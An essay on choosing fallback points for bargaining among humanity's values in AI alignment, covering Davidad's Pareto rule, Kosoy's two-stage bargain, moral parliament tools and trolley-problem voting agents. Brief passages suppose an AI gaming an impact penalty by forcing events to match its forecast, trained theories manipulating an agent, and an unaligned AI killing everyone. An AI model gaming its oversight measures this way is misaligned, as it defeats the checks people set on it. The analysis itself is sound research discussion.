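A person who objects to every powerful AI, whatever it does, would empty the list even without Dave. Someone could object this way without being cruel, because they sincerely believe that no machine should ever decide humanity's future and prefer a poorer world in which none does. Two people could also empty the list between them if one rejects every future that a certain group controls and the other rejects every future that it doesn't.

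In the discussion of Davidad's list, Cederborg adds Gregg and Jeff, who are both committed to punishing heretics but define heresy differently. Every person is a heretic according to at least one of them, so any improvement in anyone's life makes the world worse for Gregg or for Jeff. Cederborg later points out that this holds even if the baseline is a world in which everyone feels as though they are on fire.

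Economists often call a reform a Pareto improvement without considering people who want their neighbours to burn in hell. This omission does little harm in a debate about taxes, where such people have no veto. It matters more under a rule that gives every extrapolated person a veto, because those people could then block an agreement.

### How stubborn the objector has to be

Ordinary hostility would not rule out every agreement that leaves everyone better off. A commenter on Cederborg's post imagined nine heretics and one fanatic, with an AI that can make twenty cakes. The fanatic gains 1 from each cake he gets and loses 1 from each cake a heretic gets. If he receives eleven cakes and each heretic receives one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off.

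The Nash solution with equal weights for the ten people selects this division. If the fanatic didn't care what happened to the heretics, everyone would get two cakes. If each cake given to a heretic lowered the fanatic's utility by 9 instead of 1, he would get 18.2 cakes and each heretic would get 0.2. Under a Pareto requirement, a hostile person who is willing to trade gains bargaining strength from resenting what others receive, even without threatening to hurt them. Cederborg expects people who can only just be bribed to dominate any patched version of the proposal.

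Bob's objection is different because no number of cakes would make the lenient AI acceptable to him. He ranks every world with a lenient AI below the world without one. This does not require infinite disutility, and his numbers in the table are small.

No lottery between punishing Dave and leaving him alone would satisfy both men. If the AI punishes Dave with probability p, Bob's expected utility is p − (1 − p), which is at least 0 only if p is at least 1/2. Dave's is (1 − p) − 100p, which is at least 0 only if p is at most 1/101. In general, a suitable lottery exists only if the product of their possible losses is no larger than the product of their possible gains. If leaving Dave alone lowered Bob's utility by 0.005 instead of 1, a 0.7 per cent chance of punishment would be acceptable to both. The rule would then permit the AI to punish Dave if the draw went against him. If the rule instead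 requires that nobody be worse off after the draw, lotteries can't help.

The commenter at first put the chance that people like Bob would leave no Pareto improvements at 20 per cent, and thought clever plans might get around their objections, such as having the AI build a successor that could not punish anybody and so had no duty to. Cederborg replied that choosing such a successor would itself be a decision about the world's future by an AI that had failed in its duty. The commenter accepted the argument completely once it was clear that the baseline was a world where nobody had built the AI.

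The same commenter cited survey results in which over 16 per cent of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them, and over 20 per cent would take a punch if somebody they disliked got two. These answers suggest that hostility is common, but they are weak evidence that people would refuse every trade. Someone who would take one punch so that another person gets two is weighing their own harm against the other person's, and could perhaps be bribed.

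Even extremely rare refusals could matter. Suppose each of eight billion people independently has a one in a billion chance of still being an unconditional objector after extrapolation. The chance of there being no objectors is about e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. The strict rule could work only if extrapolation removed such views for a reason that applies to practically everyone, for instance because all sufficiently informed people reach the same morality. Cederborg doubts this, since Bob's view does not rest on a factual mistake.

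Davidad's phrase "as close as possible" suggests a softer requirement. His plan also limits the AI to bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, with a timer that shuts it down, so people have less to object to than if an AI ran the world permanently. But any softer requirement has to specify whose objections can be overridden. If only 99.9 per cent of people must end up at or above the baseline, a plan can push eight million people below it, and they could be the heretics as easily as the fanatics. A limit on how far anyone may fall requires a scale for each person's losses, and the loss Bob suffers from a lenient AI may take up most of his scale.

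Weights do not solve the problem either. Under the weighted Nash solution, they affect how much each party gains above the floor, but the floor protects even a party with a weight of one eight-billionth. The relative utilitarian solution without a floor would let the majority outvote Bob, but it could also let them outvote Dave.

The commenter also proposed applying the filter for hostile wishes to vetoes, to stop Bob from blocking a plan because Dave benefits from it. Cederborg answered that this would miss Bob's objection, which is to an unethical AI having power. He thinks his consent filter is more promising.

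### Four meanings of doing nothing

People use "inaction" and "status quo" in these discussions for at least four baselines. The first is the world as it is today. The second is the world as it would develop if nobody built the AI. The third is the world in which somebody builds the AI and then switches it off. Fourth, the baseline may be that everyone dies, if the likely alternative is an AI that kills everybody.

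Suppose the AI can produce ten units of something that two parties value at a constant rate, and today's arrangements serve one party much better than the other. With equal weights, the Nash solution gives each party its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted. The invented fallbacks below show how the four baselines can differ.

| Baseline | Fallback (well-off party, poor party) | Nash agreement |
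|---|---|---|
| Today's world | (4, 1) | (6.5, 3.5) |
| The world as it would develop without the AI | (4, 3) | (5.5, 4.5) |
| The AI switched off | (7, 0) | (8.5, 1.5) |
| Everyone dead | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |

In every row, the agreement preserves the gap between the two parties' fallbacks. Using today's world as the fallback therefore makes the well-off party's three-unit lead permanent, although both parties gain equally from the agreement.

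The second row assumes that the poor party would have caught up a little without the AI. The two rows can differ far more for individuals. Suppose a woman with a fatal illness would be dead within a year if nobody built the AI. If the baseline is today's world, an acceptable plan must leave her at least as well off as she is now. If the baseline is the world as it would develop without the AI, her fallback is less than a year of life, while a healthy young person's is decades.

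In the third row, the well-off party owns the company that would build the next AI. The commenter who discussed Bob suggested this baseline and pointed out that if the AI did nothing, its makers or another group would probably try something else. Under this baseline, whoever is likely to control the next attempt has a stronger bargaining position.

The split in the last row is equal only because both parties rate universal death at 0. If the well-off party rated it the same as receiving two units, the agreement would move to (6, 4), so a party that minds extinction less would get a larger share.

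The baselines also differ in what happens when somebody objects to everything. If the baseline is a world in which nobody built the AI, the list of permitted options may be empty, because the AI cannot restore that world once it exists. If the baseline is the AI being switched off, that option is always on the list, because the AI can always refrain from acting. Cederborg notes that somebody might regard an AI that never acts as a harmless object and any action by it as a catastrophe. Inaction would then be the only permitted option. If the baseline is universal death and somebody prefers it to every alternative, death is the only permitted option.

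Davidad uses two of these descriptions for different purposes. His floor for bargaining is a world with no superintelligence. Elsewhere, he would penalize an AI for changing the world more than its task requires, compared with a status quo in which no powerful AI systems act. An AI might try to reduce this penalty by forcing events to follow its forecast of the status quo. To prevent this, he would have the AI treat human behaviour as deeply uncertain, so that the best way to keep the penalty small is to leave people alone. A bargaining baseline also depends on a forecast, so people who disagree about the future will disagree about who an agreement would leave below the floor.

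### Protecting the fallback

A baseline is useful for bargaining only if it stays the same while the parties negotiate. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, points out that it often doesn't. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, you might have them arrested instead of going home, so their payoff without a deal depends on how they behaved in the talks. Similarly, according to the abstract of *BATNAs in negotiation*, people often describe the best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) as independent of the other side even where the two sides' alternatives depend on each other.

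Critch suggests looking for fallbacks in boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. If a boundary is strong enough, or a social convention protects it, each side can walk away and use whatever is inside its own boundary. Otherwise, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing which side they would be on. If so, they might count as having already agreed without communicating, because each could work out what the other would accept.

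Cederborg replies that people like Gregg and Jeff would not have agreed, because each thinks leaving heretics in peace is a grave wrong. A thicker veil of ignorance, which also hid people's moral convictions, might produce an agreement. But Gregg would have no reason by his own standards to keep it, so the baseline would rest on an argument about fairness rather than on his consent.

Boundaries also protect what people already have, so this fallback favours people who benefit from existing arrangements. Someone with a large estate can walk away from a bargain more comfortably than someone with no home. The fallback may not even keep people alive. Davidad, who also works on boundaries, says that failing to help someone does not violate a boundary. An AI that respected boundaries would therefore need separate goals, such as providing clean water and food. Boundaries between people hold partly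 because crossing them is difficult or risky. A sufficiently powerful AI could cross almost any boundary with little difficulty or risk, so the fallback would depend on the AI's own restraint.

### Kosoy's two bargains

In an online discussion in 2021, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed using everyone's death as the disagreement point, because she expected an AI that did not share human values to kill everyone. This guarantees each person an outcome they consider no worse than death. She recognized that this might not be enough protection for a famous person whom millions of others want to mistreat. She thought the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would protect such a person better than the Nash solution, unless users' maximum possible gains were extremely unequal.

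Kosoy then suggested bargaining twice. Everyone alive when the AI starts is a user. Let xᵢ be everything that user i experiences, x₋ᵢ everything that the other users experience, and y whatever else people care about that nobody can observe directly. User i's utility uᵢ may depend on all three. For the first bargain, Kosoy replaces it with

(Dᵢuᵢ)(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible experiences x′ of the other users.

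The altered function rates an outcome as if everyone else were having exactly the experiences that user i would like them to have. What they really experience no longer affects it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The users bargain with the altered utilities, and universal death is the disagreement point.
2. The AI works out how much each user would get from that agreement according to their original utilities. These numbers become the new disagreement point.
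3. The users bargain again with their original utilities, and this gives the final outcome.

For example, suppose Sam wants Ruth to be tormented. Ruth's life is worth 10 to her if she is unharmed and 2 if she is tormented. Sam's life is worth 2 to him if she is unharmed and 10 if she is tormented. Death is worth 0 to both, before and after the alteration. If they bargain once, with everyone's death as the fallback, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give Ruth a 50 per cent chance of torment, and each of them has an expected value of 6.

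In Kosoy's first bargain, Sam's altered utility is 10 whatever happens to Ruth, because it treats her torment as already taking place. He gains nothing from her actual torment, so the agreement leaves her unharmed. By their original utilities, she gets 10 and he gets 2. This outcome becomes the disagreement point for the second bargain, which changes nothing because any chance of torment would leave Ruth with less than 10.

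The second bargain matters when there are gains from trade. Suppose Ruth and Sam each also practise a private ritual that raises their own utility by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 1 through disgust. Both rituals remain after the first bargain, because each altered utility is calculated as if the other person's ritual were absent. The new disagreement point is therefore 9.1 for Ruth and 1.1 for Sam. In the second bargain, they can both give up their rituals and return to 10 and 2.

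The Nash solution selects this trade, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution adds a 3 per cent chance of Ruth's torment. Under the latter, each person receives the same fraction of their ideal gain. Sam's ideal gain is 1.8, because it includes a chance of Ruth's torment large enough to cancel everything she gains from the trade. Hers is only 0.99, so Sam must gain more than she does. The second bargain uses Sam's original wishes, so they affect how the two divide any surplus, although they cannot reduce Ruth's outcome below 9.1.

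The first agreement is always available in the second bargain, so that bargain can't run out of permitted options as Davidad's can. The procedure also limits what a majority can do. Kosoy's example is a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and would prefer that it not happen anywhere. In the first bargain, this preference counts as already satisfied, so it has no effect on what other people do in private. A wish that others be happy is treated the same way there, but it can shape the second agreement.

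Another participant objected that Sam might want to experience Ruth's suffering through a detailed simulation of her. Her suffering would then be part of his own experiences, which the alteration leaves alone, so the new disagreement point would include it. If the simulated Ruth counted as a user instead, Sam would have to experience whatever she wanted. Kosoy hoped a better mathematical account of what it means to run a mind would solve this, but admitted this was unclear.

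People who don't yet exist are not users, so they matter only if users care about them. Kosoy conceded that somebody could fill a private utopia with low-status people to lord it over. She also accepted that if a tenth of users refused to share power with future people, those users would keep their tenth of the power permanently. She considered both results much better than extinction and thought the AI's makers would need the agreement of existing people to start.

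Users also have a reason to lie about what they want. Kosoy proposed giving each user an AI lawyer to argue for them, so that skilled negotiators would have no advantage. One participant replied that a lawyer could help a client by claiming that some acceptable outcomes were worse than death, which would rule those outcomes out. If enough lawyers did this, no outcome would be left and everyone would die. Kosoy agreed that the idea was unsatisfactory. One of her alternatives was for the AI to learn people's values from records made before they had a reason to deceive it.

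A single user who sincerely prefers universal death can still block the first bargain if the preference concerns y, the facts that nobody experiences. Bob's objection to an unethical AI would be such a preference if he would rather everyone died than let it rule. For such people, Kosoy considered a stronger alteration that also treats y as ideal. It can't be applied to everyone, because then nobody's preferences would determine y. The other participant worried that using it on anyone too willing to let the bargaining fail would also affect altruists who fear enormous suffering in the future. Kosoy was prepared to use it on those who would truly insist on extinction, and thought there were few of them. The procedure could then leave them with a future they consider worse than everyone's death.

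## What simulated parliaments, trained agents and human judgements show

The arguments about fallbacks so far rest mostly on small invented cases. Researchers have also built a moral parliament in software, trained artificial agents to follow several moral theories at once, and asked members of the public to judge compromises between groups.

### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built the Moral Parliament Tool for donors who are unsure which moral outlook is right. The parties are worldviews, each of which combines moral commitments with an attitude to risk. The user assigns delegates to each worldview in proportion to their credence in it, then picks a method for dividing a budget among projects, such as MEC, a vote or a Nash bargain.

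Each worldview assigns weights to general features, such as benefits to animals or to future people. Each project has a scale (the good it would do if one fully valued all its effects) and a breakdown of its benefits by feature. The tool uses these numbers to calculate the project's utility for each worldview. By default, utility rises with the square root of a project's funding, so returns diminish.

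In Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, each worldview's fallback is to spend its own share of the budget as it likes, as in the proposal by Kaczmarek and colleagues. The tool uses this fallback to compute the Nash solution. Rethink Priorities thinks the fallback suits organisations whose departments control their own money, but individuals less well. It also chose the fallback because it makes bargaining easier to distinguish from the other methods, which is a good reason for a teaching tool but does not show that the fallback is right.

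Rethink Priorities adds that maximizing the product of gains raises the problem of comparing value across theories. This is a mistake, because the Nash solution does not depend on the worldviews' units of utility.

The tool rarely finds a bargain. As with charity B, two worldviews with different favourites will usually pool their money only on a second choice that each considers more than half as good as its favourite. The threshold can be lower in a larger parliament. If six worldviews have equal shares of the money and none values another's favourite, each would do better by jointly funding a project it considers a fifth as good as its own favourite than by spending its sixth of the money separately.

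Rethink Priorities also modelled a parliament on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. The Nash bargain behaved much like proportional shares without bargaining. But the tool cannot represent deals over time, such as one worldview lending another its share of this year's budget, so it may understate how often worldviews could gain from a deal.

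One of the tool's builders later described the experience in an online discussion of "deep democracy", the idea that AI should serve a compromise among everybody's values. The builder's impression was that the Nash results were very sensitive to the fallback, that bargains were rare under plausible fallbacks, and that anyone happy with the fallback got disproportionate power. When the fallback was for each worldview to spend its own share, there were usually no good compromises. A neutral zero as the fallback produced compromises, but many worldviews would rather have had their own share.

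The builder gave an example in which one worldview cares about suffering everywhere and the other only about local matters. If gains are measured from the status quo, option A gives them 2 and 10, and option B gives them 4 and 6. B wins because the product of its gains is larger, at 24 to 20. If gains are measured from the worst possible outcome, they might be 10,002 and 12 for A, and 10,004 and 8 for B. A then wins by about 120,000 to 80,000. As in Abdullah's rat experiments, the worldview for which the fallback is worse loses influence.

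### One published allocation with three fallbacks

A published case lets us check the builder's impression. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues give six worldviews equal numbers of delegates and have them divide a grant for fighting COVID-19. The Social Engineer aims to transform health systems for future societies. Rule of Rescue puts people in immediate danger first, Capabilities aims to give everyone the freedom and resources to flourish, and Redress aims to make up for past injustices in healthcare. The other two are a Utilitarian and a Libertarian.

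Each worldview assigns a project a number on each of six dimensions, including the age of the people it helps and whether it saves lives or improves them. Multiplying the six numbers gives the utility of spending the whole grant on that project.

| Worldview | Air filtration | Mask mandates | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer | 0.151 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.346 | 0.016 |
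| Rule of Rescue | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.310 | 0.002 | 0.059 |
| Capabilities | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.108 | 0.239 | 0.240 |
| Utilitarian | 0.246 | 0.608 | 0.300 | 0.665 | 0.591 |
| Libertarian | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.206 |
| Redress | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.049 | 0.097 |

These figures reproduce the published result that MEC gives the whole grant to vaccine research, which totals 1.34 against 1.21 for outreach. But the Utilitarian worldview contributes half of the research total, mainly because it gives full weight to so many kinds of benefit that all its scores are high. If each worldview's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, outreach totals 3.56 and research 2.64, so the relative utilitarian solution gives the whole grant to outreach.

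The next table shows the Nash bargain with equal weights and constant returns to funding. Under the second fallback, no project receives any funding. The third fallback is the anti-utopia point for the five projects.

| Fallback | Research | Outreach | Antivirals | Filtration | Worse off than with own shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each worldview spends its share | 33% | 33% | 17% | 17% | None |
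| No project funded | 35% | 45% | 20% | 0% | Social Engineer, Capabilities |
| Anti-utopia point | 27% | 63% | 10% | 0% | Social Engineer, Capabilities, Rule of Rescue |

In the first row, each worldview funds its favourite. No Pareto improvement is possible, so there is nothing to bargain about. Mask mandates get nothing because they are no worldview's first choice, even though the Utilitarian rates them almost as highly as its favourite.

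The other two fallbacks produce compromises. Air filtration loses its funding because only Capabilities ranks it first, and Capabilities gets two thirds as much from either vaccine project. In the second row, the Social Engineer, which values little besides research and filtration, does about an eighth worse than it would with its own share, and in the third it does nearly 30 per cent worse. The builder's impression is therefore correct in this case. Someone who favoured outreach could nearly double its funding by choosing a different fallback, without changing any worldview's scores.

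None of this shows how to spend a real grant, because the projects are hypothetical and Clatterbuck and colleagues assume that they all have the same scale. Clatterbuck (2025), in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, calls the examples a proof of concept. Scale matters a great deal. When Rethink Priorities used the original tool and multiplied the scale of one hypothetical project, a campaign to warn the public about threats to humanity's survival, by ten, the Nash bargain went from giving the project little support to favouring it, while approval voting still did not favour it. The team also found it hard to agree on the numbers for many worldviews and projects, and doubted that the tool could properly represent moral theories built on duties and prohibitions.

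### Agents trained to vote

The Moral Parliament Tool calculates an agreement directly. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) describes an early experiment that instead trained voting programs to compete for control of an agent. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each voting program represented one moral theory and earned reward when things went well by that theory's standards. At each step, the programs spent part of a fixed budget on votes for or against the available actions. The agent weighted the votes by the credence in each theory and took the action with the highest total.

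Ecoffet and Lehman call this "Nash voting" after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy. Unlike the Nash solution, the method uses no fallback or product of gains, and an equilibrium can be worse for every party than some other outcome.

They tested the method on simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch the trolley to a track with two people, or do nothing and let it hit everyone on the main track. With ten people on the main track, the theories rate the options as follows.

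| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose switching, even though switching is an obvious compromise that is nearly the best option for both theories. It always chose the best option according to the theory with the higher credence, however small the difference in credence.

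To see why, suppose that in a single vote utilitarianism has a credence of 0.51 and the utilitarian voter puts its whole budget on pushing, which gives pushing 0.51 weighted votes. The deontological voter has 0.49. Whether it votes against pushing, for something else or both, it can narrow the gap by at most 0.49. Pushing still wins, so the utilitarian voter has no reason to settle for the switch.

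If the fallback is the anti-utopia point, (−10, −4), switching brings gains of 8 for utilitarianism and 3 for deontology. The credence-weighted Nash solution then selects switching outright for any credence in utilitarianism between 1/4 and 8/9. Nash voting's failure to compromise is therefore not evidence against Nash bargaining.

Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the theories failed to compromise partly because training had tailored each one's votes to a known opponent. In another experiment, they varied the opponent during training, so each side might face utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial theory that rated switching much worse than pushing. When they then tested utilitarianism against deontology, the agent sometimes switched. Their explanation is that training cannot tailor a theory's votes to defeat an opponent whose aims are unknown.

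This can only be part of the explanation. In a single vote, a theory with a credence of 0.51 can get its favourite option without knowing anything about its opponent. Uncertainty about the opponent can matter only if the theories must spread their votes over several moves, or if training stops before they reach an equilibrium. Ecoffet and Lehman report that training was unstable and a stable equilibrium was often hard to reach. The experiment shows that ignorance of the opponent can change how trained theories vote, but not that it reliably leads to compromise.

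Under Nash voting, the stakes also had no effect when the agent faced only one dilemma. The theory with the higher credence won whether the trolley threatened two people or many. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row and didn't know how many lives the second would involve, the theories saved some of their budget if the stakes in the first were low. Their influence then depended partly on the stakes, as it does when Jenny bargains over both her choices at once.

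A second method, which prevented the theories from voting tactically, scaled their utilities to equal variance and added them up, weighted by credence. It readily chose the switch as a compromise. But it had the same weakness as Abdullah's grant programme, in which an application that nobody would fund could change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology, to a dilemma in which switching kills one person and doing nothing kills more. The agent never pressed the button, but in many cases it stopped switching the trolley and did nothing.

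For example, suppose ten people are on the main track and the agent scales the utilities for this decision alone. Without the button, it switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. With the button, which widens the range of utilitarianism's utilities, it switches only if that credence is above about 77 per cent. Nash voting did not have this problem.

Ecoffet and Lehman also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that a theory might steer the agent into situations where its rivals have much at stake, to make those rivals use up their budgets. Theories in one person's mind cannot threaten each other, but a designer who trains them as separate competitors may give them something close to that ability.

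The experiments used tiny worlds and two or three theories, with moral values that the researchers wrote in by hand. They show how certain voting rules behave when programs learn to exploit them, but provide no evidence about which compromise is morally right or how a large modern system would act if its designers trained it this way.

### How people judge compromises

*Intuitions of Compromise* reports experiments on whether people prefer the product or the sum of utilities. Participants, all US adults, imagined that a local health department wanted their opinion on three proposals affecting three equal-sized groups. The proposals would shorten waiting times or journeys, lengthen lives, or make medical visits cheaper. Participants chose the "best compromise".

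In one scenario, the first proposal would save the three groups $51, $1 and $1 per visit, the second $1, $101 and $101, and the third $51 each. The second has the largest total savings, $203 against $153 for the third, but the third has the largest product of the three groups' savings, 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

Some participants also saw charts. In one kind, the area of the bars showed the sum, and in the other, the volume of a box showed the product. The table shows how often participants chose each rule's proposal when the rules disagreed, and how often they chose the favoured proposal when the rules agreed. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

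| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People clearly preferred the proposals with the highest product, even when the chart was designed to display the sum. But without charts, they chose the proposal with the highest product more often when a different proposal had the highest sum than when the same proposal had both. This suggests that something besides the product influenced their choices.

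One possible explanation is the design of the scenarios. Every outcome in this set was 1, 51 or 101, so with three equal groups, the product and the sum strictly disagree only when one proposal gives everyone 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third 1. The figures therefore show that most people prefer an even division to one that leaves a group with almost nothing. Many rules that favour equality would also select the even division.

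Two further results support the product more specifically. The researchers found the same trend in a second set of scenarios, with outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101. Participants also preferred the product's proposal when it conflicted with a rule based only on the worst-off group, or with a sum that penalises inequality. The researchers leave open how people arrive at these judgements and do not claim that people multiply in their heads.

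The study is much less informative about the fallback. The researchers say they set the disagreement point at one, the lowest outcome in any scenario. But their formula multiplies the outcomes without first subtracting one, so it measures gains from zero. In the example about medical visits, the product favours the even division whether gains are measured from zero or one.

A worse fallback would change this result. If rejecting all three proposals made every visit cost 50 dollars more, the even division would give each group a gain of 101 dollars, for a product of 1,030,301. The uneven one would give gains of 51, 151 and 151, for a product of 1,162,851. The Nash solution would then rank the uneven division above the even one, as it would for any price rise above about 30 dollars. If people still chose the even division, the answers that seemed to support the Nash solution would count against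 it. The example scenario does not specify what would happen without an agreement, so the answers do not show what people think the fallback should be.

The researchers also gave the scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the product and sum rules gave different answers, GPT-4 preferred the product, even more strongly than people did. But when the rules gave the same answer and outcomes were limited to 1, 51 and 101, GPT-4 beat chance only after reading a description of the product rule. It did better on the random scenarios. Claude 3 performed similarly, while smaller models were closer to guessing. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would judge a compromise.

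How much the choice of rule matters depends on the data. The researchers applied both rules to three existing collections of moral judgements, including the Value Kaleidoscope, which lists values for and against acts such as lying to protect a friend. The rules gave different answers in 1,521 of the Value Kaleidoscope's 98,694 cases (about 1.5 per cent) and in one per cent or less of the cases in the other two collections. They disagreed in 17 per cent of the random scenarios.

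Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) studied unequal bargaining positions directly in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*. They asked people with no stake in the outcome for the morally best way to split a fixed amount. In one experiment, two parties held a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another, they could trade with a third party. In both, the judgements overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and standard bargaining models predicted them precisely. When the money was a donation, the judgements instead favoured redistribution or equality.

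People therefore do not always share Rawls's view that bargaining advantages are irrelevant to justice. Their view seems to depend on whether they see the situation as a negotiation. A donor who is unsure between moral theories seems closer to the donation case, since no theory has contributed anything. An AI that serves all of humanity could fit either case. Its makers might regard their control of the technology as a legitimate bargaining advantage, while everybody else might see its benefits as something to share out. The choice of fallback depends on which case applies, and asking people what is fair in each case cannot settle that.
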